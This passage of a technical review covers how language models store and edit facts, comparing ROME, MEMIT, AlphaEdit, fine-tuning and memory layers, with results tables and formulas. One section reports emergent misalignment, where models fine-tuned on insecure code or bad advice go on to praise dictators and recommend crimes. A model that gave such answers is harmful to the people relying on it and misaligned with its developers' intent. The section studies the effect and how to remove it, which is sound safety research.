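| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Writing to knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME can alter all roughly 10 million weights in one matrix, but it leaves more than 99% of the model unchanged. The model's score on neighbouring facts fell by less than three percentage points. The test is lenient, though, because it compares only two answers and misses cases where a third has become more probable than both. The edits also work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark.

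### MEMIT: thousands of facts over several layers

ROME's edits interfere with one another. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found that ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, but deteriorated from 32 onwards. The paper introduced MEMIT, which calculates the weight changes for a whole batch of facts together and spreads them over several layers.

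In GPT-J, those are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent first finds the vector that layer 8 would have to pass on for the model to give the new answer. The program writes a sixth of the required change into layer 3 and reruns the model. It then writes a fifth of what remains into layer 4, and continues in this way until layer 8 supplies the rest. The change to each layer's matrix is

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

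The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between their target and current outputs. The term $K_1K_1^\top$ accounts for overlaps among the new facts. The term $C_0$ protects the old facts and equals the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by $\lambda$, which is typically 15,000. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that $\lambda$ sets how strongly the layer retains its old associations relative to the new ones.

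MEMIT balances the new fact against old ones instead of forcing an exact match as ROME does. For a single fact, its change therefore has the same direction as ROME's but covers only a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the gap between the layer's current output and the requested one, where $s = k^\top C_0^{-1}k$. Averaged over ordinary keys, $s$ equals the number of neurons in the layer divided by $\lambda$. For GPT-J that is 16,384/15,000, or about 1.1, so the output for a typical key moves roughly half as far as requested, and later layers supply part of the rest.

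After 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more probable in 73.7% of cases, compared with 83.5% before editing. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, all three figures were about 50%, the level expected by chance.

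Both methods are now mainly of historical interest. In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B and required the model to write out each new answer. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions with made-up answers, MEMIT succeeded in 26% of cases, and the model's average score on five general tests fell from 57% to 26%. AlphaEdit, a successor that confines changes to directions that existing keys hardly use, succeeded in 65% of cases and kept the average at 55%. However, in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) found that its performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

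### Tracing scores and edit success

ROME worked best at roughly the layers where causal tracing had shown the largest effects, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those layers store facts. But both results were averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores each fact, a fact traced to layer 17 should be easier to edit at layer 17 than a fact traced to layer 5.

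Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. They scored each edit mainly by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. For example, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 achieves 0.7 of a possible 0.8, a score of 0.875. A layer's tracing score was the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers centred on it.

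At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two scores was −0.13, so facts that tracing located there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing score explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. Nearly every other edit succeeded, which also left tracing little to predict. Success with new wordings is a fairer test because it varied more between facts. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in that measure, and adding the tracing score raised this to 30.3%. Tracing was still almost useless for choosing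 a layer, but the choice of layer can't be the main reason an edit generalises or fails to, because about 70% of the variance remained unexplained.

The result hardly changed when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects. They did this to address another possible objection, that the tracing effects for most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit will hit some of them. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for the ZsRE dataset, and for a localisation method that sets internal vectors to zero instead of restoring them.

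Perhaps inserting a falsehood is simply the wrong task to compare with tracing, which measures how a model recovers a true answer. Hase and colleagues altered the task in four ways and tried each version with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five adjacent layers. The ranges below cover the four methods:

| Task | Aim of the edit | Variance explained by the layer | Added by the tracing score |
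|---|---|---|---|
| Standard edit | Make a false answer more probable | 68–95% | 0.1–0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject | 7–75% | 0–1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less probable | 64–93% | 0–0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more probable | 38–91% | 0–1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the model give the true answer even when noise hides the subject | 35–70% | 0.3–3.2 points |

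Fact forcing has no practical use, but it most closely resembles tracing because both use the same noisy input. Even there, tracing added at most 3.2 points. The erasure result is more surprising, since where a model stores a fact should matter most for removing it. However, an edit can make "Paris" less probable by promoting other answers at a later layer, without changing the stored fact.

Causal tracing correctly singled out the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens, but it was much less informative about which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others, and they summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which implies that it matters where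 information enters. Their source is a study of layer order that Meng and colleagues cite for the opposite claim, that swapping layers changes little. Both readings could be right if swapping layers is harmful only when they are far apart.

GPT-J is small and old by current standards, but newer models show a similar pattern. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, used MEMIT to edit 500 facts at once in models that start from a fully masked answer and fill in its tokens over several steps. Edits succeeded across many layers but worked best in a range of early to middle layers, as they did in comparable ordinary language models. That range partly overlapped the tracing site.

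### Overriding a fact during recall

The work on redundant recall paths described earlier offers one explanation. A model transforms the vectors for a name several times before it can answer. Hochman and colleagues therefore suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a transformation that recall needs, which is not necessarily where the model stores the knowledge. For example, a layer might convert the vectors for "Angela Merkel" into a form that later layers use to look up her mother tongue. Editing that layer could make the model answer "French" even if "German" was stored in a later layer.

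The strict version of this idea doesn't fit all the evidence, because ROME succeeded at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, and it seems unlikely that each of those layers performs a step essential to recall. A looser version is more plausible. Every MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a strong enough vector for "Rome" can outweigh "Paris" at whichever layer it is added, as long as later layers can still read it.

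If edits only override the old fact, it should still be in the model, and *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that it often is. After edits with ROME and MEMIT, a sparse mask, which switches off selected parts of the model, restored original answers. The mask was trained on a small set of edits but also worked for facts outside that set, so many edits must depend on the same mechanism. The paper suggests that this mechanism is attention, with the new vector capturing the attention of later tokens while the stored association stays unchanged.

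Park and Jo found another sign that an edit can be narrower than the fact it is meant to change. They fitted their edits to a diffusion model while every token of the new answer was masked. When the edited model then predicted the whole answer correctly, revealing the first token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 33–53% of cases. For four-token answers, the success rate was only 27%. It rose to 73% when they also fitted the edits to partly revealed answers, using the same layers and formula for the weight change. The choice of layers had therefore been adequate, but the original edits had trained the model only for fully masked answers.

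### One fact at a time or all together

In early comparisons, fine-tuning looked like a poor way to edit facts. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to the order of training. Earlier editing studies trained the model on one fact until it had learned it, then moved on to the next and never returned. Ordinary fine-tuning makes repeated passes, called epochs, through the whole set.

The researchers compared the two orders on 1,000 ZsRE questions, using the same weights and the same method, FT-M, which fine-tunes a chosen MLP layer on the complete answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, changing to epochs raised the share of edits that succeeded from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 67.2% to 91.8% when the questions were reworded. In Mistral-7B, the success rate rose from 41.1% to 100%. The change did not help a method that trained on only the last token of each answer, whose success rate stayed at zero.

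They also divided the 1,000 questions into five groups and followed each group through training. After training on one fact at a time, success was 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%, from the first group to the last. With training in epochs, every group reached at least 97%.

A small calculation shows why the order can matter so much. Suppose that one number in a layer's output must rise by 1 for the Eiffel Tower and fall by 1 for the Louvre. Their keys have length one and overlap by 0.6. Fitting the Eiffel Tower first raises the Louvre's number by 0.6, so it now has to fall by 1.6. Fitting the Louvre then lowers the Eiffel Tower's number by 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, undoing almost all of the first edit. Each further pass over both facts leaves 36% of the previous error, so after five passes the error is below 0.02. The same weights could therefore hold both facts, but one pass was not enough to find the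 right values.

So the forgetting in those early comparisons was real interference, but it wasn't evidence that the facts couldn't be separated. Repeating the facts did not fully protect the rest of the model. With one example per update, FT-M still lowered LLaMA-3-8B's average on the general tests from 57% to 39%. Larger batches, which average the gradients of several examples, avoided much of this drop.

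### Fine-tuning at 160 locations

Yang and colleagues then compared five choices of which weights to train in each of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers: the whole layer, its attention, its whole MLP, and each of two MLP matrices alone. They fine-tuned each of these 160 locations separately on the same 1,000 questions. Almost all the edits succeeded at nearly every location, and the same was true in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

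Edits worked best with new wordings when made in the early layers (roughly 3 to 8). Success fell in the middle layers and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP helped the edits generalise, but training a single matrix did less damage to general abilities, as did editing later layers. For LLaMA-3-8B, Yang and colleagues chose the MLP's second matrix in layer 22, well beyond the early and middle layers identified by tracing.

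They also tried fine-tuning all the parameters, but left it out of the comparison because the edits worked poorly and disrupted general abilities. This is the closest case to the dense updates of pretraining, but it doesn't establish that dense updates inevitably entangle new facts with everything else. These runs repeated the same 1,000 questions, whereas pretraining keeps returning to other material, which corrects some of the damage. The size of the steps may matter too. The matrix in layer 22 has about 59 million weights, less than 1% of the model, so a learning rate that suits it could be far too high for updating 8 billion weights at once.

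### One hundred thousand edits

With the chosen locations, epochs and larger batches, Yang and colleagues increased the number of ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from 3,000 to 100,000. Success stayed close to 100% and the models kept their general abilities, although fewer edits carried over to reworded questions. The general abilities of models edited with the two rival methods fell sharply after 20,000 edits. Yang and colleagues then made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, which afterwards gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones. Its average score on the general tests fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

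One matrix has ample room for 1,000 facts. The idealised memory described earlier needed about 27 weights per fact, so even 100,000 facts would take 2.7 million weights, under 5% of the matrix in LLaMA-3-8B. Although a pretrained matrix already holds other things and its keys aren't random, this estimate makes it unsurprising that so many locations could absorb 1,000 facts.

The run is strong evidence against strong entanglement between facts and general skills. The general tests included translation and grade-school mathematics, and performance on them would have collapsed if every fact depended inseparably on the same weights. The run is weaker evidence about entanglement between related facts, because the tests didn't check whether changing one answer altered the answers about similar subjects. The model also got more than 40% of the reworded questions wrong, so many edits changed the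 response to a sentence without changing the fact more generally. The rival methods had a harder task, since they made their edits in sequence, while Yang and colleagues' method could return to every fact many times. To add a new edit immediately, their method would have to train again on the accumulated set.

### From successful edits to claims about storage

ROME shows why a successful local edit doesn't prove local storage. Its third step searches for whatever layer output would make the model produce "Rome", whether or not that layer had previously supplied "Paris". In practice, Hase and colleagues found that edits worked just as well at layers where tracing showed little sign of the fact.

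Success at 160 locations also doesn't show that the model spreads each fact over all of them. The ZsRE answers were made up, so no location held them before training. Each location was tested in a separate copy of the model with all the other weights frozen, so the whole difference between the old and new models lay in that location. The sweep supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the capacity to acquire knowledge is broadly distributed, but it doesn't show that existing knowledge is distributed in the same way.

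Better evidence about where a fact is stored requires control interventions at other locations. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied a model with an explicit memory made up of parts it calls experts. For each fact, one expert supplied 93–98% of what the model read from memory, and intervening on a different expert left recall intact. The paper also tested whether the model read from the same expert when the fact was the second step of a longer question. In an ordinary transformer, comparable evidence would be an edit that makes the old answer unrecoverable, along with edits of the same size elsewhere that leave it intact. ROME and MEMIT don't meet this standard when a mask can bring the old answer back.

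## What else changes when a fact is learned or edited

A model that learns a new fact can go wrong in two opposite ways. It may fail to draw consequences that should follow. For example, after an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should answer "Arabic" when asked what language he speaks, but it may answer "Syria" instead. It may also change answers that should have stayed the same. One model that had learned a text in which vermilion is the colour of joy then described sand and polluted water as vermilion. Only the second failure is evidence of entanglement, since the first suggests that a new fact can be too isolated from the model's other knowledge.

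### Consequences that do not follow

The DiCaprio example comes from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* by Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024). They used RippleEdits, a test by Cohen and colleagues of the facts surrounding an edited one. In four of its six tasks, the answers should change. If an edit relocated the Eiffel Tower, one task would check whether the model gives its new country. Two others would check whether the model gives the new location when a question uses another name for the tower or only describes it. The fourth covers logical implications, such as a new sibling relationship that should hold in both directions. In the other two tasks, the answers should stay the same, as the tower's height would. Qin and colleagues note that editing methods typically score above 90% on the edited fact but struggle to pass 50% on even the simplest of the tasks that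 require a change.

MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, tests edits with questions that require a chain of facts, such as which language people speak in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A wrong answer is ambiguous, because the model may be bad at chaining even unedited facts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, avoided this problem by asking much simpler questions. They applied nine editing methods to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, making 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" is now the wrong answer. They also did the reverse, editing the model with "is not English" and asking it to complete "is". With MEMIT, Llama-3-8B gave the edited answer this often:

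| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98% | 69% | 98% | 82% |
| ZsRE | 96% | 87% | 95% | 84% |
| MQuAKE | 97% | 60% | 96% | 79% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 78% | 6% | 74% | 44% |

The second and fourth columns of percentages should be close to zero. Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited versions of Llama-3-8B answered only 4–8% of the negated questions wrongly, although they still failed the reverse test 34–56% of the time.

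Their explanation is that editing resembles an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that forces a chosen output. The procedure optimises for "English" and includes no cases where that output would be wrong. The position of the edit probably matters too. These methods change the output at the last token of the name, which can't draw on later tokens, so the edit favours "English" whether "is" or "is not" follows. Only processing at later tokens can take account of "not". The same limit applies to facts learned in pretraining, so a fair baseline is how often an unedited model completes "is not" with "French". If it does so nearly as often as the edited model produces "English", the edit behaves like an ordinary fact and the problem is how the model handles negation.

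The results of the second test are harder to explain away. Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether statements of the new facts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", were true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer directly for 93% of CounterFact facts but judged only 37% of the corresponding statements true. On MQuAKE the figures were 70% and 15%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model usually rejected the new facts even though it usually gave them when asked directly. The old fact apparently survived and still determined the answers to true-or-false questions, which fits the earlier evidence that models partly use different neurons for different tasks.

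Rules show the same problem. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each expressed as a formula, a description and a worked example. Causal tracing in GPT-J pointed to layers 2–4 for formulas and descriptions and layers 13–15 for examples. Averaged over four models, editing the two groups of layers separately scored 50 percentage points higher than the best rival method on a measure of consistency across the three forms. The choice of layers may explain little of this gain, because the rival methods edited each form on its own, while the new method wrote all three into the same model.

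### Predicting which other answers change

Qin and colleagues tried to predict whether an edit would reach a related fact. For each pair of facts, they calculated the gradient of each answer's probability and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients. This measure is close to the gradient overlap in the one-step formula, so there was good reason to expect it to predict an edit's effect on related facts. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, its correlation with how well the related answers changed was as high as 0.85. However, the points fell into two clusters, apparently successful and failed edits, which can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within each cluster.

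Gradient similarity also helps explain some strange failures. A statement and its negation had very similar gradients, and models edited to make Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". For a question about his language, the answer "Syria" had a gradient much more similar to that of the edited fact than "Arabic" did. In a model trained on Chinese and English, gradient similarity between the two languages was close to zero, and edits made in one rarely worked in the other.

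However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the two tasks where answers should stay the same, which weakens the case for using gradient overlap to predict unwanted changes. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, did find a correlation between gradient similarity and the change in an unedited fact. They tested 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited fact in each of three models, and the correlation was 0.31–0.69, depending on the model and editing method. They measured the size of each change regardless of direction, whereas Qin and colleagues measured increases and decreases separately, which may explain the disagreement. Baser and colleagues also chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations.

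A simpler measure worked better, with correlations of 0.70–0.92. It is the similarity between the two facts' internal vectors at the last token of the subject in a single layer. This makes sense for the five editing methods tested, which all write to MLP layers at that token. Interference in those layers depends on how much the keys overlap, while the full gradient also covers layers the edit doesn't change.

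Facts about different subjects often overlapped. In GPT-J, the vector for Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with the vectors for 1,257 other facts in a collection of 11,427. In one cluster of 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects. These correlations identify which facts an edit is most likely to disturb, but they don't measure how serious the disturbance is. Baser and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the overlap causes it.

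### Thousands of edits and AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, confines each edit to little-used directions so that small disturbances don't add up over a long series. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys of a sample of facts to preserve. The method finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ whose eigenvalues are close to zero, puts them in the columns of a matrix $U_0$, and forms the projection

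$$P = U_0U_0^\top .$$

It then adds $\Delta P$ to the weight matrix instead of $\Delta$. If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, $Pk = 0$ for every preserved key $k$, so

$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk .$$

The outputs for the preserved keys stay the same however large the edit is. The directions that $P$ keeps are called the null space of the preserved keys.

Suppose all the old keys lie along the first of two coordinates and the new fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). To leave the old outputs unchanged, the edit can change only the weight on the second coordinate, so raising the new fact's output by 1 requires a weight change of 1/0.8 = 1.25. A new key of (0.995, 0.1) would require a change of 10. The outputs for the old keys would still not change, but the output for a fact missing from the sample would shift a lot if its key had even a small second component.

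Suresh and Hariharan confirmed AlphaEdit's main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. In each cell below, the first number is how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and the second is how often it still preferred the true answer for neighbouring subjects (both in percent, on CounterFact):

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
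| Llama-3-8B | 8 / 89 | 99 / 69 | 49 / 49 | 69 / 53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 / 87 | 97 / 66 | 48 / 47 | 48 / 45 |
| GPT2-XL | 22 / 78 | 100 / 66 | 49 / 51 | 48 / 52 |
| GPT-J | 16 / 83 | 100 / 76 | 48 / 51 | 98 / 62 |

By 5,000 edits, every model was choosing between the old and new answers at about chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. A full null space doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered to 98% after another 5,000 edits, and they leave open whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation. The scores for neighbouring subjects are more informative because they had already fallen by 8 to 21 percentage points at 2,000 edits. The original AlphaEdit results contain a similar drop. The projection protects the facts in its sample, which may not include close neighbours of the edited fact.

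The method also failed on two of the newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where it made the new answer more likely than the old one less than half the time. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B. In Gemma-2, a normalisation step rescales the MLP output before it joins the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the calculation. They also found that the edited models' writing was often incoherent, worse than originally reported, and couldn't determine whether the editing or the published code was responsible. On a reading-comprehension test with yes-or-no answers, Llama-3-8B's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 after 10,000 edits.

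Much of this damage probably comes from the order in which facts are edited rather than from the model's limited capacity, since fine-tuning with repeated passes through 100,000 facts largely preserved general abilities.

### How researchers measure unwanted changes

Most of these results depend on locality scores, which measure how well an edited model preserves its other answers. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual scores miss most of the change. One common score checks whether the model reproduces a reference answer word for word. Before any editing, Llama-3-8B's answers agreed with the reference on only 33% of 2,000 ZsRE test questions, and even the answers that agreed almost never used the same words. Another score is the lenient two-answer comparison that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME on neighbouring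 facts.

One proposed test compares the edited model with the original by checking whether the most probable next token for each unrelated question is still the same. The test was run while varying the MEMIT setting that controls how strongly old facts are protected by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, as protection weakened, the score on the usual two-answer comparison fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while agreement on the most probable token fell from 95% to 74%.

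The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two editing methods. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scored 45% and MEMIT 43% on a common measure, which counts correct tokens while feeding the model the reference answer. But after editing with AlphaEdit, the model's most probable token matched the unedited model's for only 33% of unrelated questions, compared with 46% with MEMIT.

The new score's low figures overstate the loss of facts, while the older scores understate it. The new score counts a model as changed if its reply used to begin with "The" and now begins with "Paris", even if both replies are correct. Something like this probably happened on ZsRE, where exact matches with the reference answers rose from 0.2% to 5% after editing with MEMIT, perhaps because the edits taught the model to answer more briefly.

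### The spread of a single new text

Ordinary training can also change unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, wrote 1,320 texts, many of them absurd, around 12 keywords such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" and "haggis". They trained a model on one text at a time by adding it to 20–40 consecutive batches of ordinary training, then tested how much more probable the keyword had become in unrelated sentences on the same theme. If $c$ is such a sentence and $w$ the keyword, the score is the average of

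$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid c)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid c)} .$$

This effect is called priming. It was strongest within a theme, so "vermilion" spread to other questions about colour much more than to questions about jobs or countries. It also depended on how surprising the keyword was in the new text. Priming was very weak if the model had given the keyword a probability above about 0.001 before training, and often strong if the probability was lower. Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, so this wasn't just a difference between rare and common words. Showing the model a text three times, 20 batches apart, was enough to produce the pattern.

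The one-step formula doesn't fully explain the threshold. The gradient on the keyword's score is proportional to $1 - p$, which is 0.9 for a keyword with probability 0.1 and 0.99999 for one with probability 0.00001. The first step is almost equally strong in both cases, though the surprising keyword needs more steps before the gradient shrinks. If this were the full explanation, priming should grow as the model memorises the text. It did in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the cause is still unknown.

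Sun and colleagues found two ways to reduce priming while the models still learned the text. Rewriting a text so that it led up to the surprising word more gradually cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Llama and Gemma. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96% and left memorisation of the text largely intact. Results were similar in the other two models. Storing the text in the model's weights therefore did not require this much spread.

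### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. After Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects other than programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in that study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not become misaligned (*Follow the Gradient*, 2026). The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B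 on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

The exact rates may not be reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they change substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

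*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) summarises the two main kinds of explanation for this spread. Minegishi and colleagues attribute it to superposition, where strengthening one feature also strengthens others whose directions overlap with it. Soligo and colleagues argue that a model learns to be generally bad more easily than it learns to be bad in one area.

Nadaf tested whether the shared structure exists before the harmful training. He recorded Qwen2.5-14B's internal vectors for the same response after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences defined a small set of directions, which were similar across four subjects, including code. When he removed these directions from the model's internal vectors throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions had no such effect. Adding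 the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the directions matter in this model, but Nadaf's fine-tuning runs didn't reproduce the contrast between insecure code and teaching examples. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the teaching version.

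Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that one general "evil persona" explains the spread. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training examples in the original model's internal vectors. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to draw more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models merely told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

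They also compared the directions associated with misalignment in different fine-tuned versions of a model. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice increased its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. So several kinds of bad advice may share a structure, but it doesn't seem to cover every dataset.

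### Tangled storage or shared structure

A change to one fact could spread because unrelated things are stored in overlapping directions or weights and interfere with each other. It could also spread through useful shared structure. For example, a model that represents what kind of person is speaking can use that representation in conversations about medicine, money and code, so a change to it will affect all three. Better separation should fix the interference, but separating useful shared structure would reduce some of the model's ability to generalise.

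If the unwanted changes come from tangled storage, reducing the overlap should remove them and leave the lesson and its proper consequences intact, whereas if they come from shared structure, removing that structure should also damage the lesson and its consequences. Shared structure should also make the side effects depend on the meaning of the training data, even when the tokens hardly change. Betley's contrast between insecure code and the teaching version fits this prediction, though the contrast did not appear in Nadaf's runs, which weakens the case. When Nadaf removed the shared directions, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, as expected if the structure is shared.

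For facts, the evidence is more mixed. Gradient overlap predicts both the wanted consequences of an edit and, less reliably, the unwanted changes. The overlap that should update the model's answer about DiCaprio's language after an edit to his citizenship may also make it answer "Syria" to the negated question. The pruning experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that much of this spread is avoidable, because the pruned model kept the text but lost most of the priming. However, their memorisation score tests only whether the model can complete the original text, so pruning might have left an isolated memory, like an edit that the model can recite but not use. Asking the pruned model about the text's consequences, as RippleEdits does for edits, would help to decide between these explanations. If the model still drew those consequences but no longer called sand vermilion, the priming was unnecessary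 interference.

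## Confining new facts to a few memory slots

A model can learn a new fact by changing only a few slots in a large memory table, and it then forgets much less than after ordinary fine-tuning. In the main experiment, accuracy on other questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, that model was pretrained with its memory table. Tables added to an ordinary model after pretraining have worked less well, and new facts that share slots still interfere with each other.

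### How a memory layer works

A memory layer replaces one of a transformer's MLP layers with a table. Each row, or slot, holds a key and a value, both of them trainable vectors. An ordinary MLP layer has a similar structure, but a typical input activates a large share of its neurons. A memory layer may have a million slots, and each token reads only a few. For the internal vector $x$ at one token, the layer works as follows:

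1. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix to get a query $q$.
2. It finds the $k$ slots whose keys have the largest dot products with $q$. Call this set $I$.
3. It applies a softmax to those $k$ dot products, which gives shares $s_i$.
4. It returns $\sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i$, the weighted sum of the values in those slots, after rescaling it by an amount that depends on $x$.

Comparing the query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million combinations, and the layer compares each half of the query with only one list.

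If no token in a text uses a slot, changing that slot's value does not affect the model's predictions for that text. This is not true of ordinary weight matrices, because every token uses every row. But many texts use some of the same slots, so changing a slot to store a fact from one text can still affect predictions for others.

### Choosing the slots to update

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, update only the slots that a new text uses much more than other texts do. At each training step, the program counts how many times the batch reads each slot. It then scores the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that picks out the words characteristic of a document. Finally, it updates the values of the $t$ highest-scoring slots and leaves every other weight alone, including the keys. The score of slot $i$ is

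$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1},$$

where $c(i)$ is the number of times the batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n(i)$ is the number of those in which the model reads the slot at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches of ordinary pretraining text.

Suppose a batch about the Eiffel Tower makes 1,000 reads. It reads slot A 40 times and slot B 10 times, but slot A also appears in 900 of the background batches and slot B in only 4. The scores are

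$$A: 0.04 \times \log\frac{1001}{901} = 0.004, \qquad B: 0.01 \times \log\frac{1001}{5} = 0.053.$$

Slot B scores about 13 times higher than Slot A, even though it has a quarter of the reads. Slot A may help with something general, such as grammar, so changing it would be risky. A slot that appears in every background batch scores zero.

### One thousand facts in sequence

Lin and colleagues replaced the MLP in layer 12 of a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters with a memory of one million slots. Each token reads 32 slots for each of four queries. The researchers rewrote 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, as statements and trained the model on one fact at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single statement. With $t = 500$, a step could change 0.05% of the slots.

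They compared this with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, both applied to an ordinary model pretrained on the same data. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to each matrix the product of two thin, trainable matrices. It trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but the product generally changes every entry of the matrix and affects every token.

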